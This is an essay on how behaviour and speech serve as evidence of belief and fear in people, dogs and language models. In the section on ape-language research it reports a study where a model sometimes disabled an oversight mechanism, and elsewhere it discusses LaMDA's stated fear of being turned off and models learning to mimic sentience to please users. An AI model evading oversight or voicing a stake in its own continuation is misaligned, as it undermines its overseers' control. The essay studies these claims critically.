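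Nisbett and Wilson thought that in such cases people come up with a plausible cause for what they do, as an onlooker would, rather than observing the real one. In a study with Nancy Bellows, Nisbett had students read about a woman applying for a job. He varied the facts in her file and compared each fact's real influence on the students' judgments with the influence they reported. When they judged her intelligence, the two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. When they judged how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, so their reports were a poor guide to what had influenced them. Other people, who heard only a brief description of the facts and guessed their influence, gave much the same answers as the students.

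In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's study and found clear evidence that the students did have some access to how they had judged the woman. John Adair and Barry Spinner objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study has misled people because it tests whether shoppers know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper could correctly report that she compared the stockings and settled on the last pair, yet have no idea why that pair appealed to her.

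Some newer evidence supports the other side. In five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then to report how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's decision process from their choices, and compared it with the report. Morris says the results challenge the classic idea that people have little insight into how they decide. It would not be surprising if people knew that they had cared more about rent than about the view, but did not know that they tended to choose whatever was on the right.

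Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own sensations, evaluations and plans better than observers do. The shopper who says that the last pair is the best probably does think so, but she is wrong about why. So these experiments give us little reason to distrust someone who says that a bath is coming, and much more reason to distrust her account of what made her think of it.

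#### Choice blindness

Experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues are more worrying, because they concern what people prefer, not just why they prefer it. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many went on to explain a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen was not wearing any.

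In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions, which may matter more to people than which of two strangers is prettier. People filled in a survey on a clipboard with a hidden flap, which reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When they read their answers back, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

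Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to say so, and others may not have had much of an opinion before they were asked. If they had no opinion, their first answer did not reliably report one, and if they did have one, their later defence of the opposite view misreported it, however sincere they were. Either way, one answer to one question was not enough to show what they believed. The experimenters would have done better to ask again in different words or to see how people voted, which is the kind of checking we have to do with animals.

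### Saying one thing and doing another

People also sincerely say things that their behaviour seems to contradict, like the visitor who calls the glass walkway safe but hesitates to step on it. Albahari mentions a man who says that the bulb in a room is broken and then reaches for the light switch. Jenson describes an experiment by Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin in which people refused to put on a sweater that they thought had belonged to Adolf Hitler, even after hearing that it had been thoroughly washed. In another of Rozin's studies, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they agreed that it was harmless.

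Jenson thinks it is natural to explain these reactions by saying that, at some level, the people who refused to wear Hitler's sweater believed that evil had got into it, and the people who were reluctant to eat fudge that looked like faeces believed that it was faeces. The claim about the fudge seems wrong. Someone who believed it would want to know who had put faeces on a plate, and would be horrified to see another person take a bite. The people in the study were only reluctant to eat the fudge, and disgust at how it looked is enough to explain that. The sweater is a less clear case, because it doesn't look disgusting. But people may refuse to wear it out of respect for Hitler's victims, without believing that anything has got into the wool.

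Jenson also relies on the implicit association test. In one version, people sort faces and words as fast as they can, pressing one key for a white face or a pleasant word and another for a black face or an unpleasant word. The pairings then change, so that black faces share a key with pleasant words. Most people are slower the second time, including many who say they like black and white people equally. In a review of data collected online, the average preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations on the test but only 0.31 in self-reports.

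These figures show less disagreement than Jenson suggests, since on average people admitted to a preference in the same direction, though a weaker one. The same person can also score quite differently on the test on two occasions, and later reviews found that scores predict behaviour only weakly. The test measures how easily people pair two things, so treating it as a measure of belief assumes that an association can be a belief. A woman who is slow to pair black faces with pleasant words may have picked up an association from years of television without holding any matching belief. Mandelbaum's work on implicit attitudes suggests that they sometimes involve more than association, but reaction times alone can't show whether they do.

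We should be careful about which behaviour we treat as evidence against what a person says. Reaction times, hesitation and disgust are poor evidence that she doesn't mean it. Her choices when she has time to think and something to lose are much better evidence. If a man says a bulb is broken and goes out to buy a new one, he believes it is broken, even if he flicked the switch out of habit. But a landlord who says a house is safe and won't let his own children sleep in it gives his tenants good reason to doubt him.

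### When the body disagrees

The same caution applies to conditioning experiments, where what people say sometimes differs from how their bodies react. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed slides of different colours to three patients with brain damage, and sounded a very loud horn after one of the colours. Healthy people's palms soon start to sweat when they see that colour. The first patient, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides of the brain, could say afterwards which colour came before the horn but did not sweat at it, although the horn itself still made the patient sweat. The second patient had damage to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering facts and events. This patient sweated at the colour but could not say what it signalled. The third patient, who had damage to both regions, did not sweat at the colour and could not say what it signalled.

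People who think that there are two learning systems would expect this result if one system produces knowledge that we can state and the other produces bodily reactions. Those who think that all human conditioning comes from reasoning can easily explain the first patient, who may have known that a horn was coming but lost the part of the brain that turns this knowledge into sweat. The second patient is harder for them to explain. They can suggest that this patient knew during the experiment that the horn was coming but had forgotten it by the time anyone asked, which is plausible for someone with a damaged hippocampus. If they are right, the patient's sweating was evidence of a belief that the patient could no longer report a few minutes later.

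Healthy people can show a mismatch too. The people who expected a shock less after a run of shocks, but sweated more, showed the Perruchet effect, which Pierre Perruchet first reported in 1985. It is natural to take them at their word. They seem to believe that a shock is less likely because the run is due to end, and they would presumably bet that way if asked. Their sweating reflects something other than this belief. This supports the sceptic up to a point, because a dog's trembling may be no better a guide to what it believes. But it only gives us reason to trust speech over reactions that people can't control, not over bets, and the animals that did best in the experiments described earlier were doing something much closer to betting than to sweating.

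#### Learning without knowing it

In 2020 Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard found no convincing evidence that people learn to fear a signal without being able to say what it signals. They reviewed 41 studies in which researchers had tried to hide the connection between a signal and something unpleasant. Most had serious weaknesses, such as poor ways of finding out what people had noticed, and better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness. There were also signs that studies finding no such learning had gone unpublished.

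What people report depends partly on how researchers ask. In experiments from the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "uh-huh" after every plural noun. People began to say more plurals, and at first they seemed not to know why. When later researchers questioned them at greater length, everyone who had learned also turned out to know about the connection between plurals and the murmur. But the long questioning may have given some people the idea. If a researcher asks whether you noticed anything about the colour that came before a shock, for example, you may work it out on the spot.

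Supporters of the reasoning account welcome the review because, on their view, anyone who has learned the connection has formed a belief about it and should be able to report it. Their opponents reply that the weakness of the evidence for unaware learning is not itself strong evidence against it. They can also point to the patient with the damaged hippocampus and to sea slugs, which learn with little awareness.

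The review's findings can be awkward for those who doubt that animals have beliefs. It would be reasonable to suppose that dogs always learn to fear a signal without knowing what it signals if people could easily learn that way. But if people nearly always know what is coming when they learn such a fear, then either dogs learn in a quite different way or they also know what is coming and can't say so, and the review doesn't show which.

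### Finding out without asking

When people can't talk, we already rely on other evidence of what they believe. A one-year-old watches her father put the biscuits in a cupboard, and when he leaves the room she crawls over and pulls at the cupboard door. We can hardly doubt that she thinks the biscuits are in there. Six months later she may say "biscuit" and point, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no such beliefs before then.

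Some adults lose nearly all their language after a stroke or other brain injury, a condition called severe aphasia. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man who could no longer understand or produce grammatical sentences could still reason about causes and work out what a person with a false belief would think. In 2005 Varley and colleagues tested three men who struggled to tell who had done what to whom in sentences like "the man killed the lion". They could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and solve sums with brackets. These men show that brain damage can take away most of a person's speech and leave a good deal of thought, contrary to Descartes' view that anyone who can think can speak.

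A defender of speech has two answers. The first is that written sums are symbols and choosing an answer to a question is a sort of report, so these tests may not have dispensed with language altogether. That is fair, but the men's families also knew what the men believed from watching them look for their glasses or get ready for visitors. The second and better answer is that we may trust our judgement about babies and people with aphasia only because other human beings who behave in the same way have told us what they think, and no dog has done that. But if this is right, speech is also evidence about creatures that can't speak, provided they are enough like us. We can investigate how much a dog is like us in the relevant respects, and a lack of speech is only one of the differences.

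#### How do we know what words mean?

The most serious problem for the claim that only speech is reliable evidence of belief is that we need other evidence to interpret speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Davidson imagined someone meeting a creature whose language is unknown. To work out what its words mean, she would have to watch its behavior and surroundings, and suppose that it has beliefs and desires that make sense of what it says. If it makes a certain sound whenever rain starts and then goes indoors, the sound may have something to do with rain. But she could not begin to interpret the sound if she could never treat behavior such as going indoors as evidence of what the creature believes.

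Children also start without definitions. A child learns the word "bath" partly because people say it while they run the water, and she can see what they are about to do.

Davidson's followers can reply that in these cases we work out beliefs and meanings together, and that behaviour might not be definite evidence of any belief until there are words to go with it. This reasonably describes how we come to understand a stranger's more complicated beliefs. But the method only works if behaviour makes some beliefs more likely than others before we know what any of the words mean. Anyone who accepts this can't also say that behaviour is never reliable evidence of what a creature believes.

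Behaviour also helps us decide whether to believe what people say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Moscow in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong. He keeps quiet, and if an official asks him, he may well praise them. His wife might still know what he thinks because he turns pale at a knock on the door, or takes food to a neighbour whose husband the police have arrested. She has to know a great deal about him to draw this conclusion. A stranger would probably misinterpret his behaviour, and would also get the wrong answer by asking him.

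Dogs cannot lie about their beliefs or fears to impress an experimenter, which is a small advantage of studying them. The experimenter may still misunderstand what a dog does, and the dog may respond to her unintended signals, as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners.

### Does the disagreement show that there are no beliefs?

Jenson draws a more radical conclusion from the conflicts between what people say and what they do. Jenson argues that cognitive science should stop using the concept of belief, although the rest of us can keep it. The argument compares beliefs with molecules. In the early twentieth century, when scientists still disagreed about whether molecules existed, the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen independent ways to work out how many there are in a standard amount of a substance. They all gave nearly the same number, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence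 if molecules didn't exist. Jenson argues that, conversely, if independent ways of detecting something give wildly different results, and nobody can explain the difference away, we have reason to think that it isn't there. Jenson believes that this is the situation with beliefs.

The obvious reply is that speech and action usually agree. Someone who says her train leaves at six usually gets to the station before six. We don't notice such cases because they are unremarkable, whereas psychologists design experiments to find the exceptions. Measurements can also disagree because something else affects one of them. When a thermometer in the sun reads higher than one in the shade, we conclude that the sun has heated it, and we still think the air has a temperature. Similarly, if disgust makes people reluctant to eat the fudge, their reluctance isn't evidence against their believing that it is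 fudge.

Gendler explains the exceptions by aliefs, but Jenson objects that if aliefs produce the behaviour, they play the role that beliefs are supposed to play. The beliefs that people report also don't always respond to evidence as Gendler says beliefs should. In a 1975 experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, then later admitted that they had made up the scores. Those who had heard the high score still thought that they were better than average at the task.

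This last result shows that beliefs can be stubborn, which few people doubted. The first objection would be stronger if people's stated beliefs had no effect on what they did. But the hesitant visitor does walk out onto the glass because she believes it will hold her, and her alief explains why she walks slowly.

On Albahari's view, either a sincere judgement or the right pattern of action can be enough for a belief, so the phobic visitor to the walkway can have contradictory beliefs. Jenson thinks that contradictory beliefs explain little. Suppose a professor campaigns for racial equality but, as an admissions officer, keeps turning down applicants whose names sound African American. If we say that she believes both that black applicants are equally able and that they are not, we still don't know when she will be fair or how she could change. Jenson would rather say that she has two kinds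 of representation, one automatic and one under her control, and that the automatic one tends to take over when she is tired.

That may well be a better explanation. But it is compatible with her having beliefs, just as a doctor can treat two kinds of diabetes without denying that the patients have diabetes. Jenson replies that such a broad category is useful to science only if there is something interesting to say about everything in it, and gives trees as a category that fails this test. No biological group contains all the trees and nothing else, so botanists use other groups to understand plants. Perhaps belief is like that. Even so, trees exist, and it would be a mistake to deny this because botanists have better categories.

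Jenson's argument also counts against human beliefs as much as dogs' beliefs, so it gives no particular support to the view that dogs lack beliefs. Jenson suggests categories from the philosopher Kim Sterelny as possible replacements, and these apply to both animals and people. A detection system ties one signal to one response, as when a firefly answers the flash code of its own species. A robust tracking system also produces a particular response but uses several signals. A "decoupled representation" keeps track of how things are, but its function is not to produce any particular behaviour. Sterelny is willing to call decoupled representations beliefs, but Jenson thinks he should not.

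If we took Jenson's advice, we would ask whether the dog has a decoupled representation of the bath instead of whether it believes that a bath is coming. A dog that hides at the sight of the towel, the sound of the taps and the smell of shampoo might have only a robust tracking system. A dog that acted on its expectation of a bath in several different ways would be a better candidate for decoupled representation. This flexibility is very nearly Starzak and Newen's first criterion for belief, and we would test for it with the same experiments, none of which requires verbal report.

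## What follows for beliefs and fears ascribed to AI systems?

Unlike a dog, which acts but can't tell us what it thinks, a language model writes fluently and often does nothing else. Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to predict what comes next in a vast amount of human writing, and then usually train them further to give answers that people find helpful. If real speech were the only certain sign of thought, as Descartes held, language models would be much better candidates for thinkers than dogs.

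In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked his conversations with a language model called LaMDA. One included a reply describing "a very deep fear of being turned off" and comparing being turned off to death. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA had feelings and urgently needed protection. Google fired him for violating its data security policies and called his claims wholly unfounded. The stated fear has a propositional content, that someone will turn LaMDA off, and is clearer than anything a dog could express, but a dog trembling under the bed may still be a more convincing case of fear.

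### Why a model's word counts for less

Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch explain why in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). They describe a "gaming problem", which arises when a system without feelings uses data from humans to mimic the behaviour that would persuade us it has them. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and it was designed to produce what a person might say in reply to the same prompt.

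Evidence supports a claim only if we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman is fifty times as likely to say she is afraid of flying if she is afraid as if she isn't. Her saying so then multiplies the odds that she is afraid by fifty. But LaMDA might well have produced its sentence about being turned off whether or not it was afraid. If the odds that it was afraid were one to a thousand before the conversation, they were still about one to a thousand afterwards. A parrot that has learned to say "I'm hungry" to get a laugh may still be hungry, and LaMDA's sentence, though weak evidence that it was afraid, is not evidence that it wasn't.

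A model's complaints about its feelings would not be much better evidence of sentience if they were persistent. Birch and Andrews imagine asking a model for an advertisement for a soldering iron and getting a complaint that it is anxious, miserable and tired of not being treated as a person. They point out that their own essay would soon be in the training data of some models, so a model could produce this complaint by imitation. A model could also learn to sound sentient without being so if its training rewards high satisfaction scores and users are happier when they think they have a sentient companion.

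The problem also applies to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot detects the pressure and produces an expression modelled on a typical human response, so its grimace is not evidence that it feels pain.

Animals don't usually raise this problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it knows everything people find persuasive and has decided to persuade them. Pets are a partial exception, since they learn which behaviors get a response from us. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining gets it outside. A dog could likewise learn that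 trembling delays a bath, but only from its few owners, whereas a language model starts with the writings of millions of people.

The gaming problem is less serious for belief than for feeling, which is what concerns Birch and Andrews. A program that mimicked a strong chess player's moves well enough, even in new positions, would be playing strong chess. Similarly, a model that made the choices of someone who believed a bridge was unsafe, in all sorts of situations that nobody had written about, would have to keep track of whether the bridge was safe. On some theories, that is most of what it takes to believe the bridge is unsafe. It is much less clear that a system that mimicked pain perfectly would feel it.

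### Are language agents believers?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, according to several leading theories, some existing systems have beliefs. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. The program looks up the relevant sentences, passes them to the language model, and uses the reply to decide what to do next.

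Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. One of its residents had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence stored in its memory that affects what it does later, and the best candidate for a desire is a stored sentence about what it wants.

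If believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, the party planner seems to have beliefs. It also has them if having beliefs means behaving in ways that make sense in light of them, because its many conversations would have little in common apart from the party. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism is more demanding, since it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on his view, language agents without experiences would still be borderline believers if they had the other dispositions.

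The agent seems to give representationalists their easiest case, because it has inner sentences that anyone can open and read. Containing sentences isn't enough for belief, since a diary contains them too, but the agent's sentences also help to control what it does. That distinguishes the agent from a diary, though it doesn't show that the sentences mean to the agent what they mean to us. The programmers chose English so that the language model could process the files, and "the party is at five" already had a meaning before any agent stored it.

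A sceptic will say that we are projecting minds onto text, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers saw motives in moving shapes. When a model writes that a bridge is unsafe, the sceptic sees only the beliefs of the people who wrote its training data and of whoever reads its answer. This objection is serious because text written in the first person invites projection even more than moving triangles do. But the sceptic still has to explain how a model can answer sensibly about a case nobody has written about before. If it combines what many people have written to reach a new conclusion, that conclusion may not match what any of them believed.

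Others ask whether talk of beliefs helps us predict what a model will do, and set aside what belief really is. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. It lets us test whether a model has beliefs, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a useful description can be false.

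### Does a trained network only associate?

People sometimes dismiss language models by saying that they only learn which words go together. This claim is ambiguous in the same way as the claim that a dog has merely formed an association. It could describe how the model learned, what it has retained, or what it consists of.

The histories of the two subjects overlap too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by rewarding what they do, to the theories psychologists used to explain conditioning. In 1951 Marvin Minsky built one of the first artificial neural networks in consultation with B. F. Skinner. The network, which had forty connections, simulated rats running through mazes. When a simulated rat reached its goal, the machine strengthened the connections that had just been active. Later reinforcement learning also drew on prediction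 error from the Rescorla-Wagner model.

A modern network is still a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. But the encyclopedia's entry warns against treating each unit as a concept. The connections therefore don't link ideas, such as "toucan" and "green", so the objection that such links cannot be true or false doesn't apply to them directly. Whether a particular network has anything like a thought about a toucan depends on how it uses its connections.

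Critics of networks used to have a stronger argument. Someone who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can skip twice the first time she is asked, but critics doubted that a network could reliably handle such new combinations unless its designers built in rules for combining symbols.

The 2025 revision of the entry reports evidence against this. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on a range of related tasks to improve their ability to learn, not just their performance on one task. The networks then interpreted new combinations of familiar elements much as people do. In 2025 Wang and colleagues reported that networks could also learn to pick up a new word from a single example. These networks were trained on transcripts of speech to children, about as much as a child might hear.

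These results count strongly against the claim that a network *cannot* combine elements systematically. They are weaker evidence about how people do it, or about what any given chatbot does, because the researchers trained the networks specifically for this kind of learning. According to the entry, researchers still disagree about whether such networks capture how human thoughts combine. Still, a model could have beliefs even if it is a network that learned from which words follow which.

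### Sixteen answers, one degree of belief

If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, it should give a high probability when asked, recommend a test, and accept a bet on the diagnosis at reasonable odds. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models are consistent in this way.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

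For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts. Three were estimates of how likely something was, given as a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. For one, the researchers just asked what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. For four, they told the model to say yes if the probability was above a certain threshold. For another four, they offered a bet, and for the other four, they said how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

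Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that the last three kinds of question matched. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not, and the probability of illness is *p*. The bet is worth taking if *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins four points is therefore worth taking when the probability of illness is above 20 per cent. A model should also recommend screening above that probability if missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

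#### Predicting one answer from the others

The researchers then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 outputs in a case. It ranges from 0 to 1, and they interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no question they used this equation:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*)

- Pr(yes) is the chance that the model answers yes.
- The logit of a probability is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero at 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below it.
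- α affects how high *z* has to be before the model tends to say yes.
- β is always positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes.

Suppose α is 4.16 and β is 3 for the bet that wins four points. A model with a degree of belief of 0.1 would take the bet about 8 per cent of the time, one at 0.2 half the time, and one at 0.4 about 95 per cent.

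Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from one set of cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they worked out *z* from a model's three estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases where the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

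Of the nine models tested, the most capable had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. Weaker models did much worse. Using two numbers for the hidden state instead of one, or a more flexible equation, made almost no difference.

For the strongest models, the researchers could also leave out all the bets, or a whole domain, when they estimated their equations and still predict the missing decisions accurately. Weaker models' answers depended more on wording. The probability at which they said yes was often higher for a bet than for a matching question in another form, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

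For the best models, the single probability that a model stated captured over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. So when a strong model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of being ill, its decisions usually fit that figure. Because we can check its statement about the patient against other things it does, we have a reason to trust that statement that we didn't have for LaMDA's statement about being turned off.

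#### Whose degree of belief?

A language model can reason its way to different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

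It may therefore be misleading to speak of what *the model* believes. Two conversations with the same model can reach different conclusions about the same patient, and the researchers could often predict a conversation's later answers better from that conversation than from another. But the other conversation still helped them predict something, so the model seems to have general tendencies that its conversations share. A dog is not quite like this, because there is only one of it at a time, even if it expects a bath on Monday and not on Tuesday.

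#### What the result leaves open

Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled whether language models really have beliefs. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions and did not try to find the degree of belief inside a model. They also warn that models may form beliefs, respond to evidence and generalise in ways quite unlike ours.

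A sceptic could add that a clinic's risk calculator also turns a patient's details into one number. If its makers had it print that number, recommend tests and price bets, that hidden number would perfectly predict all its outputs, yet hardly anyone would say the calculator believed the patient was ill. But the calculator would do this only for kidney disease, and only because somebody built it to. Nobody designed the language models around a single number for each case, and their answers are consistent across medicine, games and social science.

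The varied bets and costs are the most interesting part of the experiment because they come close to changing what the model wants without changing what it thinks. This bears on Starzak and Newen's first criterion for belief, which requires a state to combine with different desires to produce different actions. The models had these desires only because a prompt supplied them, but the strongest models adjusted their decisions in roughly the right way.

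Another doubt is whether the belief existed before the model was prompted. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before its answer, so it may have had no view about the patient until it worked one out, and then have worked out much the same view 16 times. A dispositionalist can accept this because, on their view, a reliable tendency to reach a conclusion and act on it is at least part of believing it. Someone who thinks of a belief as a stored inner state will say the experiment tested the model's judgement rather than its beliefs.

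### Lessons from ape-language research

Researchers have been wrong about animals' use of language before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the study of AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand signs. By 1978 many people thought they would soon be able to talk with apes.

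The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped so too, but then he recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted his signs. The videos showed that Nim's trainers were unintentionally prompting him with the right signs, much as the questioners of Clever Hans had shown the horse when to stop. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. He might have learned simply that if he kept signing, the orange would come.

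Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think the ape-language research went wrong in several ways. Researchers were more excited than the evidence justified. They raised the apes almost as their own children and had reputations to gain. They relied on striking anecdotes without working out how often such things would happen by chance. They also lacked a theory of what would count as language, so they did not test more ordinary explanations.

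Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research, published by 2025, on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that their developers do not want. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers had a different goal. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may have wanted to escape control, or it may have been following the prompt. Summerfield and colleagues want better experimental controls because they think the risk of scheming may be real.

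After LaMDA said it feared being turned off, Lemoine asked whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA answered that it would be exactly like death. A model that continues text plausibly is likely to agree with a suggestion like that, so the question may have prompted the answer, as the trainers' signs prompted Nim's. It would have been a fairer test to also ask whether being turned off would be like a good night's sleep, and see whether LaMDA agreed.

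Smolin and Wilder's experiment avoids most of these faults. They decided in advance what a belief should lead to, tested their predictions on new cases, and found that some models did badly. The remaining disagreement is about what their result means.

### Beliefs that change with the role

Smith and colleagues raise a different problem. We work out what an animal believes from what it wants and what it does. We can be fairly sure that an antelope wants to eat and to avoid being eaten, but nobody knows what language models want, if anything. And in an ordinary conversation, a model's only behavior is the text it produces. We might check whether a landlord believes what he says about a house by looking at where he lets his children sleep, but if a model contradicts itself, we have two statements and no obvious reason to prefer either.

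A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its instructions. In one scenario, a model reads that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House and that a security breach has occurred. The President then asks if everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that it was, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If someone then says that it can stop role-playing, it almost always goes back to describing itself as Gemini. It would be odd to say that the model had believed it was an agent or had lied to a president.

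The same researchers got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role more easily. They think the first instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, whereas the second only gave it a part to play.

An AI system's answer about what it is can express a belief even if a prompt easily changes it, because beliefs are supposed to change when there is new evidence. The instruction "you are Qwen" is evidence of a sort, especially for a system with few other ways to find out what it is. A patient who woke up with no memory would probably believe a nurse who told him his name. If a model changed its answers when it had been given no reason to think that anything was different, that would count against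 belief. But a single sentence in a prompt can provide information, set the scene for a story and give an order, and we often can't tell which of these the model's answer depends on.

### Asking a model about itself

These problems are worst when a model describes its own mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, 2026) found that safety training made three small language models less inclined to attribute a mind to themselves. They also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that went with agreeing that they were conscious. Strengthening this pattern made the models attribute much more mind to themselves, and also to animals, machines and things like rivers or mountains, and express more belief in God.

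Kim and colleagues say they are not asking whether the models are conscious, and we cannot tell from their results. The results do show that a model's denial can be as unreliable as LaMDA's claim to feel fear. If training can make such claims less likely and a change to the network can make them more likely, neither a claim nor a denial is good evidence by itself.

One of their findings suggests that the models were not introspecting at all. In every condition, the amount of mind a model attributed to itself was statistically indistinguishable from the amount it attributed to chatbots in general, as we would expect if it were applying a general opinion about chatbots to itself. People do something similar when they explain their choices by a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way, although they don't infer that they have a toothache from what they know about teeth.

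A report is introspective only if it depends on the state it describes. We could test this by changing a state inside a model, without changing the model's tendency to talk about that state, and checking whether its reports changed too. Strengthening the pattern for consciousness doesn't test this. The researchers chose that pattern because it occurred with claims to be conscious, so we would expect strengthening it to produce more of those claims, as it did.

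#### A pattern for fear

Researchers can use the same method to look for fear. They compare a network's activity on passages about frightened people with its activity on passages about calm ones, and find a pattern that distinguishes them. If strengthening the pattern makes the model's writing more anxious, or its decisions more cautious, then the pattern influences the model's behavior and isn't just an accident of the passages.

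That would be good evidence that the network represents fear, meaning it has something like the concept, but it would not show that the network is afraid. A novelist needs the concept of fear to write about a man lost in a cave, but she may not be afraid while writing. To be evidence of more than the concept, the pattern would have to become active when something threatened the system or its goals, and then lead the system to protect itself or those goals, even in a task unrelated to stories or feelings. A state like that would have part of the role that fear has in an antelope.

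Even then, the system might not fear *that* anything would happen. For that, it would also have to represent a particular event, such as someone turning it off, and treat the event as bad. A model could meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, it might represent the event accurately but not treat it as bad. Even meeting all of them wouldn't show that the fear felt like anything to the system. LeDoux thinks we can't infer feeling even from a rat's defensive circuits, and a rat's brain is far more like ours than a language model is.

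### Which animal tests still work?

A test designed for animals is useful for an AI system if the system could not pass it by mimicry alone, or if mimicking the result well enough would amount to having the mental state being tested for. The second condition often holds for belief but rarely for feeling.

| Test with animals | What it would involve with an AI system | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
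| See whether one expectation guides several kinds of action. | Compare its estimates, bets and decisions about the same case. | Yes. |
| Hide the right answer from the questioner, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. | Remove leading questions and hints from the prompt. | Yes, and it is easier than with a horse. |
| Discredit the animal's evidence, as with the chimpanzees and the stone. | Show the system that its source was mistaken. | Yes, if the situation is not a familiar one from its training data. |
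| Reverse what an action achieves. | Change what a command does in the software it is using. | Only for systems that act. |
| Make an outcome less valuable. | Change its goal or reward. | Partly, because we may only be testing whether it follows instructions. |
| Look for cries, grimaces or trembling. | Look for distressed words or expressions. | No, because it can learn these from us. |

Common ancestry gives us a reason, independent of any one test, to suspect that similar behavior in a chimpanzee and a child has similar causes. A language model is trained on our writing, but it doesn't share our ancestry and works very differently from a brain. Birch and Andrews make an exception for a computer that copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron. In 2014 researchers tried something like this with a nematode worm and used the result to control a Lego robot. Birch and Andrews think that if a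 copy of a larger brain showed the signs of pain that convince us in the original animal, we should take the possibility of pain seriously.

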